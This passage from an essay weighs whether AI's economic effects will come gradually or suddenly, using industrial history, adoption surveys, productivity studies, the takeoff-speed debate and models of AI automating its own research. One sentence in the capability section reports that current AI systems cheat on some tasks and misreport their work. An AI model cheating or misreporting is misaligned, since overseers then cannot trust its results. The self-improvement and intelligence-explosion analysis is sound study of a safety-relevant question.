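The history gives good reason to expect a delay before AI's effects appear, but little reason to expect the delay to last forty or eighty years, because most users of AI don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out.

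### Capability, use and output so far

AI's capability has changed suddenly by the standard used for earlier inventions. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, companies that build these systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the systems still cheat on some tasks, misreport their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

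AI use is spreading more slowly than AI capability is improving, but not slowly by historical standards. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve and nearly all firms eventually adopt, the share would reach half around the end of 2029 at that pace. Electric motors took ten years, from 1909 to 1919, to go from 25% to 53% of factory power capacity. But two survey readings are a weak basis for a forecast, and the comparison with motors makes AI's spread look faster than it is. The survey counts a firm where one employee uses a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, while the motor figures measure installed equipment.

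An effect on output is much less evident, even in programming, where AI is most useful. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in producing software that people want, and somebody still has to choose what to build, test it and find customers.

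Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, similar to the 0.41 points that steam added to annual growth at its peak in the 1850s and 1860s. If the executives' forecast is right, the effect would still be easy to miss in national productivity figures, which often change by more for other reasons.

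Productivity may also fall before it rises, as the theory of the productivity J-curve predicts. Kristina McElheran and her co-authors studied American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 and found that firms adopting AI lost productivity at first, especially older firms. Early adopters that survived grew faster later, though their advantage may partly reflect which firms survived. These results concern industrial uses of AI before current chatbots and coding systems, so the losses from newer systems may differ in size.

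### Do worse versions always come first?

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general reason to expect gradual change. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, somebody will probably have built one that is slightly worse. People will already be using the worse system and investing in better ones, so the transformative system will add only a little to what they have.

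The change Christiano called gradual would still be abrupt by the standards of economic history. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about eight times the growth rate of British output in 1831–73. He was arguing against the view that the change would be almost instantaneous.

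Christiano's main critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a small improvement can have a very large effect if it crosses a threshold. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees', but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies deliberately pursue whatever is useful and would not neglect such a large gain for long.

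The historical cases mostly support Christiano on capability, since Newcomen's engine preceded Watt's and gliders preceded the aeroplane. They support him less on economic effects, because an earlier, worse version changes output only if enough people find it worth using. The Wrights had a working aeroplane for years before aviation mattered to any economy, so a forecaster in 1905 could have learned little from the aeroplane's effect on output.

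*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the Substack writer oliviahelens, makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show AI is like earlier technologies.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the threshold argument. Its reproduction number compares how strongly AI helps to improve AI with how quickly further improvements become harder to find. When this number is above one, each improvement leads to larger ones, much as a nuclear reaction grows when each split atom causes more than one other to split. AI research could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also progress rapidly without crossing it. Steady progress so far is therefore only weak evidence that progress will remain steady.

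### AI that improves AI

Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Steam pumps drained the mines that supplied coal for more steam engines, and computers help engineers design better chips. But people still had to do most of the inventing. AI systems might eventually do nearly all of it, which would be the most important difference from the historical cases. Crafts recognised this possibility in 2021. He thought the essence of the industrial revolution was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'", and that AI might be another such invention because it could make research more productive.

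Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Their condition is:

$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here r is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Efficiency doubles when a given level of capability needs half as much computing. The term u is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold, or by one unit in natural logarithms. If the product of the three is above one, an increase in research effort eventually leads to a further, larger increase.

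They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at 6.5. The condition then holds if each point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic staff estimated in 2026 that the company's AI system, Claude, had made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain:

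$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

This is about 9% per point, well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r is 1.9, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, just below the 9% estimate. That estimate is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points had raised productivity only 1.2-fold, the last eight would have had to raise it 3.3-fold to reach a fourfold increase, or about 15% per point. On the other hand, a researcher who writes code four times as fast does not produce four times as much research, because experiments still need computing time.

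Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not yet been reached, but they take the possibility of crossing it seriously. They calculate that if AI did all AI research and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that no other obstacle slows research, but they discuss several that might. Good ideas may become harder to find, computing power or data may run short, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Training a leading model can also take three months or more.

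In some models, growth becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this can't happen unless the time needed to go around the feedback loop, from one generation of AI to the next, rapidly approaches zero. If each generation is twice as capable as the last and takes three months to build, capability grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate stays constant.

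People still choose the research goals and check the results, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff know more about what their systems can do, but also have more reason to believe in them.

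### From faster AI to faster growth

Even a sudden acceleration in AI research might not cause a sudden change in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and programming. It could therefore become very good at improving its own algorithms while remaining unreliable at running a building site.

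Garfinkel argues that AI would have much larger effects than earlier general purpose technologies if it replaced human labour in most kinds of work. If capital has a weight of 0.4 in the production function used in growth accounting, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 32%, because each machine has fewer people to work with it. If machines could do all the work themselves, doubling them would double output. Growth would then depend mainly on how fast the economy could build more machines.

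Garfinkel thinks the closest historical parallels would be the industrial revolution and the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming. Both changed human life more than any single technology has, but neither raised output abruptly. Farming spread over thousands of years, and British productivity growth accelerated only gradually. These parallels are therefore better evidence that AI's effects could be large than that they would be sudden.

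Work that AI can't do would limit the gain. Suppose AI takes over tasks that occupy 30% of working time, the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks. Output rises by 43% (1 divided by 0.7) and then stops rising, however much better AI becomes at the tasks it already does. Spread over twenty years, the gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, which people could reasonably call gradual. Over five years, it adds more than 7 points a year, several times the fastest productivity growth in twentieth-century America.

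Growth could continue if AI kept taking over new tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues found that automating research can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, partly because higher output funds more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* adds that fast enough automation can overcome the drag from tasks only people can do. But if the feedback is barely strong enough to keep growth accelerating, output may take many decades to respond.
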